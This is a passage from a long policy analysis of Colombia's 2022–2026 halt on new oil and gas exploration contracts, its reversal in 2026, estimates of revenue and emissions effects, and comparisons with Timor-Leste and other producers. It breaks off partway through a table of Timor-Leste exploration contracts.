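The Colombian state owns the oil and gas under its territory, and a company needs a contract with the National Hydrocarbons Agency (ANH) to explore for them. The agency has often awarded areas through bidding rounds. Companies compete by offering to invest in exploration, to give the state a share of production and sometimes to fund local communities, according to Blu Radio's *Comienza reactivación de contratos petroleros*.

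A bidding round takes several months. In 2019 the agency offered 20 blocks and opened qualification applications on 25 February. First offers were due on 24 May, counteroffers on 28 June and final awards on 5 July, and the agency hoped to sign contracts by the end of September, according to El Colombiano's *Esta es la apuesta de la ANH para aumentar las reservas petroleras*. Winners would then have six years to explore on land or nine at sea.

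Petro's government stopped holding bidding rounds, and the ANH spent the next four years administering the contracts it had already signed. The government did not need a ban to do this. In January 2025, Edwards found no law, decree or specific policy behind the halt, and none seems to have followed. The National Development Plan, which sets out each government's programme, described a move away from fossil fuels but relied on revenue from coal and oil exports to fund it.

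The halt changed little in the ANH's register of the country's land and waters, which marks some areas as available for future contracts. Almost 20 million hectares still had that label in October 2026, when the next government began preparing to offer them.

Colombia had gone without new contracts before. When María Fernanda Suárez, then minister of mines, launched the 2019 round, she said the country had signed none for more than four years. That gap followed the 2014 collapse in oil prices, and no government had announced a halt. Four years without contracts therefore does not by itself show restraint. The gap under Petro probably did, because companies had been signing contracts again since 2019 and oil was expensive when he took office. A round in his first year would very likely have attracted bidders.

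### What the halt left alone

In October 2022 Vélez promised to respect the more than 330 exploration and production contracts already in force. Their holders could keep pumping, drill new wells and search for new fields within their contract areas. Andrés Camacho, who became minister of mines in 2023, defended the halt, arguing that "more contracts do not guarantee more reserves". He wanted companies to explore areas they had held for a decade and neglected. The ANH also tightened its rules to stop companies from signing contracts just so they could resell them.

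The government even tried to increase production. In May 2024, Ricardo Bonilla, who had replaced Ocampo, announced a target of one million barrels of oil a day, up from an average of 777,200 in 2023. At the time of the treaty endorsement, Colombia was also considering exploring for oil in Venezuela, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Coal Giant Colombia Is Trying to Wean Its Economy*.

Offshore exploration continued. In December 2024 the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, working with Colombia's state-controlled Ecopetrol, confirmed what it described as the largest gas discovery in Colombia's history. The two companies had spent more than $1 billion on their Caribbean exploration campaign by the time they ended it in October 2026.

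On 18 December 2024, Colombia's environmental regulator, ANLA, also licensed the company Anadarko to drill exploratory wells in the same sea, in a block called COL-1, according to Pulzo's *ANLA retira tres obligaciones de seguimiento en la licencia ambiental*. The halt allowed this because Anadarko already had its contract. The licence was much harder to reconcile with the broader rule Colombia was recommending to other countries, since the treaty Petro had endorsed a year earlier would allow no new oil and gas fields.

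Petro also wanted to ban fracking by law, but Congress never passed his government's bill, and the regulations that permit fracking stayed in force. The government suspended three contracts held by the coal company Drummond but never terminated them, so the company and the ANH can revive them by agreement, according to Blu Radio's *Necesitamos hacer el primer pozo de fracking el próximo año*.

The halt did not cover coal, because a different agency licenses mines. Colombia joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2023, but that pledge covers power stations, and Colombia exports most of its coal. Petro's one notable restriction on the coal trade was a decree in August 2024 that banned exports to Israel because of the war in Gaza, not for climate reasons. The decree suggests that his government could put a restriction into legal form when it wanted to.

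### Endorsing the treaty

Petro announced Colombia's support for the fossil fuel treaty on 2 December 2023, at the UN's COP28 climate summit in Dubai. Sitting with leaders of small island states, he noted the paradox of an oil-dependent country joining them. He said Colombians would ask how their president could commit "such economic suicide", and answered that the alternative was "omnicide", the extinction of life on Earth. His environment ministry, MinAmbiente, said in *Colombia leads Latin America in the call for the non-proliferation* (2023) that it hoped the decision would inspire other governments to seek a mandate for negotiations.

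Susana Muhamad, the environment minister, gave a more pragmatic reason. "We are not Saudi Arabia," she told Bloomberg, arguing that Colombia should negotiate now, "not in 15 years when nobody wants our oil". The World Bank also expected demand for Colombian oil to fall sharply from 2030, and high-cost producers like Colombia tend to lose customers first.

Her argument matters for judging how much Colombia sacrificed. A government that expects its undiscovered oil to be worth little believes it is giving up less than one that expects prices to hold. It could sincerely believe that the halt was both good for the climate and sensible for the treasury. But other producers would learn less from its example, particularly those with cheap oil, which expect to be the last to lose their buyers.

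The endorsement did not change Colombian law. Amarilys Llanos of the Fracking-Free Colombia Alliance welcomed it in Dubai but demanded that the state back it up by passing the fracking ban (Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, 2023).

Colombia put its effort into diplomacy. In June 2025 it offered to host the first conference on moving away from fossil fuels, an idea that came from the treaty group. That November it led the Belém Declaration, which El Heraldo's *Colombia, España y otros países adhieren a un compromiso* (2025) describes as non-binding. It then organised the Santa Marta conference of April 2026 with the Netherlands. Vélez, by then the environment minister, also chaired the treaty group's meeting there. A year after taking on this diplomatic role, Colombia had a president who opposed it.

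### The reversal

Colombian presidents can serve only one term, so Petro could not stand in 2026. Fracking was one of the main disagreements between the candidates before the run-off on 21 June, according to Infobae's *María Fernanda Cabal le pidió a Abelardo de la Espriella denunciar* (2026). The winner, Abelardo de la Espriella, had promised to allow fracking and revive oil and gas exploration. At his inauguration on 7 August, he said he believed in the energy transition, but that Colombia must build it "from strength, not from weakness", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia’s new president backs oil and gas, a policy shift*.

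He ended the halt seven weeks later, announcing on 25 September that his government was fully reopening exploration and the signing of new contracts, including for fracking. He spoke in Santa Marta, at a ceremony for Ecopetrol's new president. Governments had met in the city five months earlier to discuss leaving fossil fuels. There was no ban to repeal, so the announcement was enough to change the policy.

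The ANH followed on 2 October with Resolution 0614, which moved 19,877,134 hectares on its map from "available" to "reserved". The agency sets reserved areas aside for study so that it can decide how to offer them and on what terms (El Colombiano, *ANH reserva 19,8 millones de hectáreas para futura exploración de hidrocarburos*). Reserved status therefore does not protect an area from drilling. The resolution covers twelve geological basins and grants no contracts. About half of the total, 9.73 million hectares, is at sea (Colorado, 2026, *Gobierno evalúa 20 millones de hectáreas para exploración de hidrocarburos*). The largest area on land, 3.7 million hectares, is in the eastern plains.

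Companies will have to wait for new contracts. Ernesto Forero, the head of the ANH, told an industry meeting in Cartagena in early November that he expected to turn the preparations into firmer offers in the first quarter of 2027. Blu Radio reported that he wanted to move quickly but without rushing. If a round opened in March 2027 and followed the 2019 timetable, companies would sign the first contracts that autumn. Nelson Castañeda of the trade association Campetrol estimated that industry decisions take three to five years to produce results, according to Infobae's *Campetrol prevé interés de petroleras en nuevos contratos desde 2027* (2026).

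Drilling could start sooner under older contracts than under new ones. Drummond wants to drill its first fracking well in 2027. Frank Pearl, who heads the oil industry's main association, said some contracts were ready to start and needed only an "administrative measure". Forero's agency is considering lifting the suspension of several contracts, according to Sada El-Balad's *كولومبيا تتحرك لإنعاش قطاع النفط بجولة جديدة للتنقيب في 2027*.

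On 29 October, ANLA removed three conditions from Anadarko's COL-1 licence. Anadarko must still submit an environmental plan for each well, but no longer needs ANLA's prior approval of it. ANLA no longer has to consult other agencies, including the navy, about the emergency plans, and a special panel of experts will not be formed. The remaining environmental obligations still apply, according to Caracol Radio's *Ecopetrol tendrá vía libre para avanzar con la perforación de Komodo-X1* (2026).

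The policy had ended, but by mid-November 2026 the new government did not appear to have awarded any exploration contracts, so the gap in new contracts that the policy created was still growing.

### Leaving the coalition, and perhaps the treaty group

Ireland's government confirmed Colombia's exit from the Santa Marta coalition in November 2026. It said that "this process is bigger than any one country", Grattan reported. Vélez, now out of office, also said that the process could continue on its own. Colombia's new environment minister, Fabio Arjona, argued that Petro's restrictions on gas had contributed to shortages and pushed some industries towards dirtier fuels.

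There is still no public evidence that Colombia has withdrawn its endorsement of the treaty, and the Initiative's page *The Bloc of Nations Developing a Fossil Fuel Treaty* does not name the group's members. Colombia may have left without announcing it, or its government may not have thought the endorsement worth renouncing.

Leaving a treaty in force is more visible than withdrawing an endorsement of the fossil fuel treaty, which requires no formal notice or waiting period. Colombia ratified the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American treaty on environmental rights, in 2024. After the 2026 election, María Fernanda Cabal, a right-wing former senator, urged De la Espriella to pull out. A country can give written notice only after three years as a party and must then wait another year, so Colombia cannot give notice before late 2027 or leave before late 2028.

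If Colombia remains on the list while it auctions new blocks, it will resemble Pakistan, which endorsed the treaty and then took bids for offshore exploration. The Initiative would keep its largest producer in name, but membership would mean somewhat less.

### What would have made the halt harder to undo

Anyone who had looked at the legal position could have foreseen the reversal. Edwards predicted in January 2025 that the next government would probably abandon the pledge. He quoted Ana Carolina González Espinosa of the Natural Resource Governance Institute, who expected only a "de facto moratorium" lasting four years. An oil company could make the same prediction and wait for the election. Other producing countries had good reason to believe that Petro was willing to leave oil in the ground, but much less reason to believe that Colombia would still do so after he left office.

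Stronger legal forms were available in principle, and each would have given De la Espriella more to do.

| Form of the halt | What a new government would need to do to end it |
|---|---|
| No bidding rounds (Petro's choice) | Start preparing a round |
| Presidential decree | Issue another decree |
| Statute | Win a majority in both houses of Congress |
| Constitutional ban | Amend the constitution, which takes votes in two consecutive sessions of Congress |
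| Ratified treaty | Give formal notice and wait out any notice period |

Petro's unwritten halt may have been the strongest policy he could put into effect on his own authority. A decree would have added little. The next president would have had to publish a repeal, which opponents could challenge in court, but that would hardly have deterred a president elected on a promise to drill. A statute would have been harder to undo, though not permanent, since New Zealand's parliament repealed its own ban in 2025. But Congress had already refused to pass Petro's narrower ban on fracking, so it would probably have rejected a general ban on new contracts too.

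That defence of his choice is fair but incomplete, because he could have asked the ANH to take areas off the available list, or created national parks, where Colombian law forbids drilling and which are difficult to abolish. His government did move in this direction in November 2025, when Vélez announced that Colombia would keep new oil and large mining projects out of its entire Amazon region. The twelve basins in Resolution 0614 do not include Caguán-Putumayo, the region's main oil basin. The new government may have left it out for other reasons, such as its remoteness or local opposition, and could still add it later.

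Legal form is only part of what makes a policy last. A new government also hesitates to end a policy when somebody would lose by it. Petro could have sought a deal in which foreign lenders reduced Colombia's interest payments for every year without new contracts. De la Espriella would then have had to give up that money to hold an auction. The $40 billion investment plan that Petro's government launched in October 2024 created no such penalty, because it sought investors for projects such as renewable energy and nature tourism, which could go ahead whether or not the ANH awarded contracts. Lenders would have had to offer a great deal to persuade De la Espriella, who regards oil as a matter of national sovereignty, to keep the halt, and the treaty group had nothing comparable to offer.

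Voters can also make a commitment harder to reverse. In a binding referendum in August 2023, about 59% of voters in Ecuador chose to end oil production in part of the Yasuní national park. The country's constitutional court had given the government one year to withdraw if the vote passed. A year later the government had barely begun to close the wells and wanted several more years to finish. It could delay carrying out the decision, but could not openly cancel it as De la Espriella cancelled Colombia's. The vote also targeted existing production, so complying would immediately reduce government revenue, whereas Petro had only stopped issuing new exploration contracts.

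## What the halt cost Colombia and what it achieved

Fossil fuels bring in about 35% of Colombia's export earnings and 10% of its government revenue, and account for about 4% of its GDP, according to the IMF's *Macro-Fiscal Impacts of Colombia's Energy Transition Plan*. Edwards's higher figure of 56% of exports covers the whole energy and mining sector. Oil and gas alone averaged 31% of exports and 9% of government revenue in recent years, in figures compiled by Universidad Sergio Arboleda (2025). Oil and coal directly employ about 105,000 people, or 1% of the labour force, according to the IMF.

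Petro's halt put only a small part of this at risk. His pledge covered new exploration contracts for coal as well as oil and gas, according to the University of Navarra's *Colombia on the brink of oil decline due to Petro's policies* (2024), but companies could keep exploring and extracting under existing contracts. Colombia gave up whatever companies would have found under the contracts it did not sign, and nobody knows how much that was. Both supporters and opponents of the halt have tended to argue about the whole industry, which makes the stakes look much larger.

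### Reserves, output and drilling since 2015

Oil and gas diverged sharply over the decade. The figures below for proven reserves and output come from the ANH's *Histórico de Reservas 2007 2025*. "New oil found" counts only discoveries that a company has committed to developing.

| | Oil reserves (million barrels) | Oil output (million barrels) | New oil found (million barrels) | Gas reserves (billion cubic feet) | Gas output (billion cubic feet) | Exploration wells | Exploration spending ($ billion) |
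|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,002 | 367 | 100 | 4,361 | 417 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 2016 | 1,665 | 324 | 53 | 4,024 | 389 | 21 | 0.72 |
| 2017 | 1,782 | 312 | 48 | 3,896 | 359 | 54 | 1.10 |
| 2018 | 1,958 | 316 | 42 | 3,782 | 386 | 48 | 0.80 |
| 2019 | 2,041 | 323 | 6 | 3,163 | 391 | – | 0.78 |
| 2020 | 1,816 | 286 | 5 | 2,949 | 381 | 18 | 0.35 |
| 2021 | 2,039 | 269 | 28 | 3,164 | 395 | 25 | 0.52 |
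| 2022 | 2,073 | 275 | 6 | 2,817 | 392 | 68 | 1.29 |
| 2023 | 2,020 | 284 | 2 | 2,373 | 386 | 42 | 1.05 |
| 2024 | 2,035 | 283 | 3 | 2,064 | 351 | 27 | 1.10 |
| 2025 | 2,020 | 272 | 4 | 1,717 | 290 | – | 0.75 |

Spending figures up to 2024 and well counts up to 2022 come from *Tendencias y Perspectivas del Sector Petróleo y Gas en Colombia* (2024), by the Colombian Petroleum and Gas Association (ACP), the industry's main trade group. ACP's 2024 spending figure is an estimate. Later well counts come from the ANH, as reported in NewsBase's *Colombia oil discoveries plunge 56%, growing economy relies overly on government expenditure*. The 2025 spending figure is rough, based on the 42% fall since 2022 given in *Infografia Entorno y Competitividad* (2026).

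Colombia's oil reserves and output barely changed under Petro. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, proven reserves fell by 53 million barrels, or less than 3%. Annual output fell by about 1%. Output had already fallen by more than a quarter between 2015 and 2021. Discoveries also fell sharply before Petro took office. They averaged 85 million barrels a year from 2012 to 2018, 11 million from 2019 to 2022, and 3 million after that.

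Companies kept oil reserves steady by getting more out of fields they already had. Of the oil added to reserves from 2019 to 2025, 96% came from known fields and only 2.6% from discoveries, according to the ANH's *Informe de Recursos y Reservas IRR 2025* (2026). Companies have extracted only 15% of the about 81 billion barrels in the known fields, so they could recover more. Each extra percentage point would yield roughly 800 million barrels, though often at a higher cost per barrel than the oil they pump now. These figures give some support to Camacho's claim that more contracts do not guarantee more reserves. The ACP replies that discoveries are the only sustainable way to replace what companies pump, which is right in the long run because every field has a limit.

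Gas has fared much worse. Proven reserves have fallen by 70% since 2012, from 5,727 to 1,717 billion cubic feet. About 300 billion cubic feet of that fall is a change in accounting, because since 2019 the ANH has separately reported the gas that operators burn in their own work. Nearly three quarters of the fall came before the end of 2022, so the halt did not start it. But annual gas output held up until 2023, then fell by a quarter over the next two years.

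Colombia exported gas to Venezuela until 2015 and has imported liquefied gas through a terminal in Cartagena since late 2016. Imports averaged about 89 million cubic feet a day in 2023, according to the University of Navarra. They have since become a regular part of supply. Colombia One's *Colombia’s Gas Imports Soar From 3% to 23%* reports that their share could reach 39% in 2026.

Both sides of the debate also cited the years of supply left, which is reserves divided by annual output. At the end of 2025 it was 7.4 years for oil and 5.9 for gas, which the ANH presented as stability. The oil services association Campetrol pointed out that the ratio had stayed stable only because companies were producing less. It calculated that at 2024's rate of output there would be 7.1 years of oil and 4.9 of gas, as reported in Infobae's *Informe reveló cifras que dejan ‘mal parado’ al Gobierno Petro*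 (2026).

Campetrol's arithmetic is right, but a ratio of seven years does not mean that the oil will run out in seven years. Colombia had the same ratio at the end of 2007, and it has since pumped about four times the reserves it had then.

### Taxes, prices, violence and old fields

The halt was one of several changes that affected the industry at about the same time. The most important of the others was probably the tax reform that Congress passed in late 2022. On top of the 35% tax on oil companies' profits, it added a surcharge that rises with the oil price to as much as 15%. The reform also stopped companies from deducting royalties from their taxable income, until the constitutional court overturned that part. The IMF thinks the changes are likely to reduce oil production over the medium to long term.

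The surcharge took effect in January 2023, the same month Vélez announced the halt in Davos, so a simple comparison of the years before and after cannot separate their effects. The ACP contrasts a rise in worldwide oil and gas investment, from $577 billion in 2023 to an estimated $603 billion in 2024, with an estimated 5% fall in Colombia. This suggests that something in Colombia put investors off, but it does not show which policy was responsible.

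The companies' own explanations give limited evidence of the halt's effect. In the ACP's 2024 survey, 41% of companies said they had cut or postponed exploration. The most common reason they gave was lower cash flow after the tax reform (67%), followed by permit delays (44%) and conflict (22%). Companies that postponed investment in production did cite the change in energy policy, along with conflict and delays. The ACP opposed both the halt and the tax, so it had no obvious reason to play down the halt.

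The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, also fell, from an average of about $100 a barrel in 2022 to $69 in 2025. Reserves include only oil that is worth extracting, so lower prices shrink them. The ANH attributes a loss of 28 million barrels in 2025 to economic factors, mainly the oil price and the exchange rate. That loss is more than half of the net fall in reserves over Petro's three full years in office.

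Violence and protest stopped work in some areas. Attacks on the industry's infrastructure rose by 54% in 2023 and blockades by 25%, according to the ACP. *Infografia Entorno y Competitividad* records 1,363 blockades and 31 pipeline bombings in 2025. Argus Media reported that the government imposed a 1% levy on coal and crude exports that year to pay for military and social spending in the violent Catatumbo region.

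The gas shortage is mainly due to ageing fields and offshore delays, not a lack of new contracts. When operators reassessed their existing gas fields in 2025, they removed 125 billion cubic feet from proven reserves, and the ANH sees such revisions as evidence that the main fields are mature. On an optimistic estimate, companies have discovered another 7,855 billion cubic feet under the Caribbean, over four times the country's proven reserves. They cannot count it as reserves yet, because about three quarters of it awaits environmental licences and consultation with local communities, and most of the rest awaits rules on pipeline connections and sales. The largest offshore project, Sirius, needs 120 community authorisations and may not start in 2029 or 2030 as planned, according to Offshore Technology's *Ecopetrol to exceed 2025 drilling targets*.

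Petro's government can still bear some of the blame for that delay, since it ran the licensing system and a government keener on gas might have pushed harder. But the fault would lie in how it handled existing contracts, and it could have handled them better without signing new ones.

The halt may also have hurt investment by changing expectations. A company that expects no new areas to explore may close its exploration office in Bogotá and neglect the contracts it still holds. Contracts required 93% of the exploration wells drilled in 2023, so companies drilled few by choice. Yet exploration spending that year was higher than in any year from 2015 to 2021 except 2017. The halt probably discouraged some drilling, but taxes and permit delays seem to have discouraged more.

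### Why most of the direct cost falls after 2026

The ACP itself estimates that oil projects in Colombia take an average of five to six years from the signing of a contract to the first commercial barrel. Companies must consult local communities, obtain environmental licences, survey the area and drill. A contract signed in early 2023 would not have produced oil until about 2028. When war in the Middle East raised oil prices in 2026, the halt did not cost Colombia any of the extra revenue, because fields under the contracts it prevented would not yet have been producing.

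The same delay weakens the claim that the halt caused the gas shortage of 2025. Without the halt, companies would still have had to sign a contract, find gas and connect it to the network within about two years to prevent the shortage.

The gap will appear later. In mid-2024 companies still owed the state about 110 exploration wells under existing contracts, all due by 2030. The ACP warned that exploration would end after that unless the government offered new incentives. De la Espriella's reversal makes that unlikely, but if companies sign the first new contracts in autumn 2027, the resulting fields will start producing in about 2033, roughly four years later than they might have without the halt.

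### A formula for the revenue forgone

A rough formula shows how much the state may have given up:

*R* = *N* × *p* × *Q* × *m* × *s* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

*N* is the number of contracts the government did not sign, *p* the chance that each leads to a commercial discovery, and *Q* the barrels in a typical discovery. The margin *m* is the price of a barrel minus the cost of producing it, and *s* is the state's share of that margin. Dividing by (1 + *r*)ᵗ converts money that arrives *t* years later to its present value, where *r* is the yearly discount rate.

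Suppose the government would have signed 60 contracts in four years, each with a 15% chance of finding 10 million barrels, for an expected total of 90 million barrels. At a price of $70 and a cost of $40, the margin is $30 a barrel. The state first takes 10% of the price, or $7, in royalties and similar payments. It then takes half of the remaining $23 in tax, or $11.50. The state therefore receives $18.50 a barrel, about 62% of the margin, or $1.67 billion in total. If the average barrel comes out ten years after the contract, a discount rate of 8% reduces this to about $770 million.

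The state would lose the full $770 million only if nobody ever drilled those areas. The halt has ended, and companies can still bid for them. If they make the same finds four years later, the delay reduces the value of those finds by 26.5% at an 8% annual discount rate (1 − 1/1.08⁴). The state then loses about $200 million, or roughly 0.05% of one year's GDP.

The result depends heavily on how much oil there is to find. The low case below assumes that discoveries would have continued at about their average rate for 2019 to 2025, and the high case assumes the much higher rate of 2012 to 2018.

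| | Oil found (million barrels) | Price per barrel | State revenue per barrel | Loss if never drilled | Loss from a four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | $60 | $13.00 | $180 million | $50 million |
| Middle | 90 | $70 | $18.50 | $770 million | $200 million |
| High | 340 | $80 | $24.00 | $3.8 billion | $1 billion |

These figures leave out gas, coal, jobs and the dividends that Ecopetrol pays the state. They also assume that discoveries are similar in size, although a few large fields usually provide most of the value. One more find like Sirius could make even the high case too low. If Muhamad was right that the market for Colombian oil will shrink, a four-year delay would destroy a larger share of the oil's value, but the oil would be worth less to begin with.

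### What the published estimates measure

The industry's estimate is far higher. The ACP calculated in 2024 that limiting exploration to existing contracts would cost the state about 40 trillion pesos (roughly $10 billion) between 2027 and 2035. It projected output from existing contracts, compared this with the output assumed in the finance ministry's medium-term budget plan, and calculated the taxes and royalties on the difference.

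This is a reasonable way to find a budget shortfall, but it overstates the cost of the halt. The ministry's forecast may have been too optimistic, and new contracts could not have filled the gap in 2027 or most of 2028. At $18.50 of revenue a barrel, raising $10 billion would take about 540 million barrels, ten times as much oil as companies discovered from 2019 to 2025. The University of Navarra reported an earlier ACP estimate of 18 trillion pesos in losses for 2022 to 2026 alone. Missing contracts can explain almost none of that, since they would not have produced anything by then.

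The IMF has published an even more alarming estimate, but it is better evidence for diversifying the economy than for or against the halt. In the IMF's model, GDP after 30 years is 12% lower than it would be if oil output stayed constant. Output falls by 95% in the model because the oil runs out, and no licensing policy could keep output constant for 30 years. The IMF also estimates that reforms to raise productivity, improve access to finance and expand other exports could more than make up for the loss.

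*Can Colombia's gas sustain it through the energy transition?*, a 2023 analysis by Moraes, Wilson and Harrison for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, projected a gas shortfall of 560 million cubic feet a day by 2030 without imports. The projection was published within months of the halt and was based on existing projects. It casts serious doubt on the ministry's claim that Colombia could meet its own demand for gas until 2042. But new contracts signed in 2023 would have done little to close the gap by 2030.

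Supporters of the halt cite a study by the insurance broker WTW and the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. According to Edwards's account of the study, Colombia could lose more than $88 billion of output by 2050 if it prepares too slowly for falling demand for fossil fuels. That equals 27% of GDP in 2019, or roughly 1% a year when spread over about 25 years. Ending new contracts reduces the risk of investing in fields that nobody will need, but it does not create industries to replace oil. Edwards, who supports the halt, wrote in January 2025 that Colombia still lacked a clear plan for building them.

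Neither side's headline number measures what the halt itself cost or saved. The ACP's comes closer, but it is probably several times too high now that the halt has ended.

### The political cost

Opponents won much of the public argument without settling these questions. Edwards (2026), in *Exploring opposition to Colombia's pledge*, found twenty articles discussing the halt in five national publications between August 2022 and December 2024. He sorted the opponents' arguments using an existing typology of "climate delay", meaning arguments that accept climate change but justify doing less about it. One senator, for example, called natural gas the key fuel of the transition and demanded new contracts to find more. None of the articles cited technical information to support the opponents' claims. Most were unbalanced, though El Espectador's coverage was fairer.

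The study shows that journalists let large claims pass unchecked, but not that the claims were false. Its typology can also make a fair objection look like obstruction. For example, someone who correctly points out that oil pays for a tenth of the budget counts as emphasising the downsides of climate policy. Edwards accepts that such arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith.

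The government also made its case badly. Ana Carolina González Espinosa said in NPR's *This oil producer announced it would move away from oil* (2025) that the government talked almost entirely about the climate and too little about local benefits such as better health. Edwards adds that Petro's speeches appealed to climate scientists abroad but were unpopular with his supporters at home, who feared for jobs and public spending.

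Polling suggests that those fears were widespread. In Arteaga LATAM's *Barómetro Petrolero* (2025), 78% of respondents said the state needed oil and gas to pay for social programmes, and 60% accepted oil and gas activity in their own municipality, up from 57% a year earlier. Industry associations supported the poll, and neither question was about new contracts. Respondents could agree with both and still want exploration to end, because revenue from existing fields would fund social programmes for years.

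There is little evidence that energy decided the 2026 election. Voters were choosing between the candidates on security and the economy as well as on oil and fracking. A useful test would be whether Petro's side lost more support in oil-producing municipalities than in similar places without oil, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. The halt was a political disadvantage because it was easy to campaign against, though it may not have changed the result.

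### Emissions, standing and money

The halt has so far prevented almost no emissions and cost almost no revenue, because the missing fields would not be producing yet. Keeping the 90 million barrels in the middle case in the ground forever would avoid about 39 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is what the world emits from fossil fuels in about nine hours. Other producers would probably replace some of the oil, perhaps half, which would halve the benefit. Most of the benefit would also disappear if companies found and pumped the same oil four years later.

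The diplomatic gains were more immediate. Colombia became the first large fossil fuel exporter in the Global South to make such a pledge, and Edwards counts the greater international attention as a limited benefit. The halt gave Colombia some credibility when it led the Belém Declaration and hosted the Santa Marta conference, because it was asking other producers to do something it was already doing. Its partner in Santa Marta, the Netherlands, had closed its giant Groningen gas field. The coalition that came out of the conference has survived Colombia's departure and may be the policy's most lasting result. Colombia kept little of the standing it had gained because its new government did not want it.

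Colombia attracted far less money than Petro's government had hoped. The government's investment plan sought $40 billion, and the IMF estimates that the energy transition needs about $92 billion in extra investment by 2050, at least 80% of it private. Some investment did come, and solar power grew from about 1.5% of the country's generating capacity in 2022 to 9% in 2024, according to NPR. But some foreign companies abandoned wind projects after disputes with local communities. Solar farms would also have been attractive without the halt, and no lender or donor seems to have paid Colombia for leaving oil in the ground.

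There is also no clear evidence that a greener reputation made government borrowing cheaper. The IMF compared Latin American bonds with environmental or social labels to similar bonds without them. The labelled bonds paid about one percentage point less interest on average, but the difference was not significant for government bonds.

In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní park untouched if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. It gave up in 2013, after receiving about $13 million. Petro, by contrast, stopped signing contracts before anyone had offered to pay, which was bolder but left him with even less to bargain with.

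### Whether other producers followed

Unlike Colombia, many Latin American countries changed their laws during 2022 and 2023 to attract oil and gas investment, with tax incentives, simpler permits and new bidding rounds, according to the ACP. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also presented himself as a climate leader but wanted Petrobras to expand. More recently, Venezuela has begun opening its industry to foreign investors who might otherwise have considered Colombia. High prices and worries about energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain most of this regional push for investment. Still, any pressure that Colombia's example put on its neighbours was too weak to be visible in their policies.

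Pakistan and Ghana, which endorsed the treaty after Colombia, did not copy the halt either.

Britain came closest to following Colombia. It produces somewhat less oil than Colombia but about three times as much gas. Its Labour government, elected in 2024, confirmed in November 2025 that it would issue no licences to explore new fields, though it would allow some drilling linked to existing ones. The North Sea has been in decline for a quarter of a century, so Britain was giving up less than its past output suggests. Labour had domestic reasons for the policy, and nothing indicates that Colombia's decision influenced it.

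## Timor-Leste, Denmark and New Zealand compared with Colombia

Among countries with an oil or gas industry, almost no government has both endorsed the fossil fuel treaty and stopped licensing new fields. Denmark, New Zealand and later Britain decided to stop licensing without endorsing the treaty. Timor-Leste, a South-East Asian state of about 1.4 million people, endorsed it in 2023 and has since signed four exploration contracts.

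| | Stopped offering new areas for exploration | Still looking for new oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the treaty | Colombia (2022–2026) | Timor-Leste, Pakistan, Ghana |
| Did not endorse it | Denmark, Britain, New Zealand (2018–2025) | Norway, Brazil and most other producers |

### Timor-Leste after Bayu-Undan

Timor-Leste was the first fossil fuel producer to endorse the treaty. Its president, José Ramos-Horta, announced the decision at a festival in New York on 23 September 2023. Oil and gas made up about 70% of the country's GDP, over 90% of its exports and over 80% of the state's annual revenue, according to Fossil Fuel Treaty's *Antigua and Barbuda and Timor-Leste join bloc of governments* (2023). Ramos-Horta said the treaty's mission included an end to "new fossil fuel ventures".

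The revenue came mainly from Bayu-Undan, an offshore gas field that was already close to exhaustion. The field stopped producing in June 2025 because it had run out, not because Timor-Leste exercised restraint. The country now extracts no oil or gas.

Timor-Leste's government relies on its Petroleum Fund, which holds past oil and gas revenue. The fund was worth 939% of non-oil GDP in 2024, according to the IMF's *Democratic Republic of Timor Leste 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), but the government spends heavily and collects little tax. Its 2027 budget is about $2.57 billion, and it expects to raise only about $300 million at home, according to RTP's *Timor-Leste continua a gastar "muito mais" do que as suas receitas* (2026). It plans to withdraw at least $1.35 billion from the fund, about two and a half times what it considers sustainable. The IMF (2026) expects the fund to run out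 in the late 2030s unless policy changes.

The government's main hope of refilling the fund is Greater Sunrise, a pair of undeveloped gas fields in the Timor Sea. According to Clark, in *Le Timor oriental prend le contrôle du projet gazier Greater Sunrise*, they hold an estimated 5.1 trillion cubic feet of gas, about three times Colombia's proven reserves, and 226 million barrels of light oil. Explorers found the fields in 1974, but a dispute with Australia over the maritime border delayed the project until 2018. The partners then disagreed about where to process the gas. Woodside, the Australian company that operated the project, long resisted Timor-Leste's plan to pipe it to a new plant on the country's south coast.

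Woodside seemed to change its position in November 2025, when it agreed to study a Timorese plant that might ship its first liquefied gas between 2032 and 2035 (Government of Timor-Leste, *Nova era de cooperação surge para a Greater Sunrise*, 2025). Eleven months later it agreed to sell its 33.44% stake to the state oil company, Timor Gap, for up to $200 million, most of it due only after the plant sells its first cargo (Offshore Engineer, *Woodside Agrees to Sell Greater Sunrise Stake to TIMOR GAP*, 2026). Timor Gap had already spent $650 million on the stakes of ConocoPhillips and Shell, and is also buying the last 10% from Osaka Gas. It will then own the whole project and carry all the risk.

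Timor-Leste now needs someone to run the Greater Sunrise project and help pay for it. The government is looking for a new operator, according to Offshore Engineer's *Woodside Exit Sends East Timor Searching for Greater Sunrise Partner* (2026). A study leaked in 2022 put the cost of the fields and a Timorese plant at $14.1 billion, about three quarters of the $18.9 billion that the Petroleum Fund held in June 2026. The earliest date for production has slipped to 2034, only a few years before the fund may be empty. Analysts have warned for at least a decade that the plan does not make commercial sense, according to Lowy Institute's *Greater Sunrise*. Ramos-Horta has called failing to develop the fields a "financial cliff".

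Burning everything in Greater Sunrise would release roughly 375 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the middle case, burning the oil that Colombia's halt might have kept in the ground would release 39 million tonnes, about a tenth as much. Timor-Leste and Colombia are both endorsers, but if the Greater Sunrise project goes ahead, it will add far more emissions than Colombia's halt could have prevented.

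### Contracts signed since the endorsement

Timor-Leste wants to develop Greater Sunrise, an old discovery, but it has also signed contracts to explore for more petroleum, which developing that field does not require. La’o Hamutuk's *Petroleum Projects and Production Sharing Contracts* (2010), a register that the Timorese research group has kept up to date, lists four exploration contracts signed between the endorsement and March 2026.

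| Signed | Company | Area | How the company obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | Eni (Italy) | 3,998 km² at sea, just south of Greater Sunrise | Bidding round |
| 8 March 2024 | HTS (Kazakhstan) | 844 km² on land | Bidding round |
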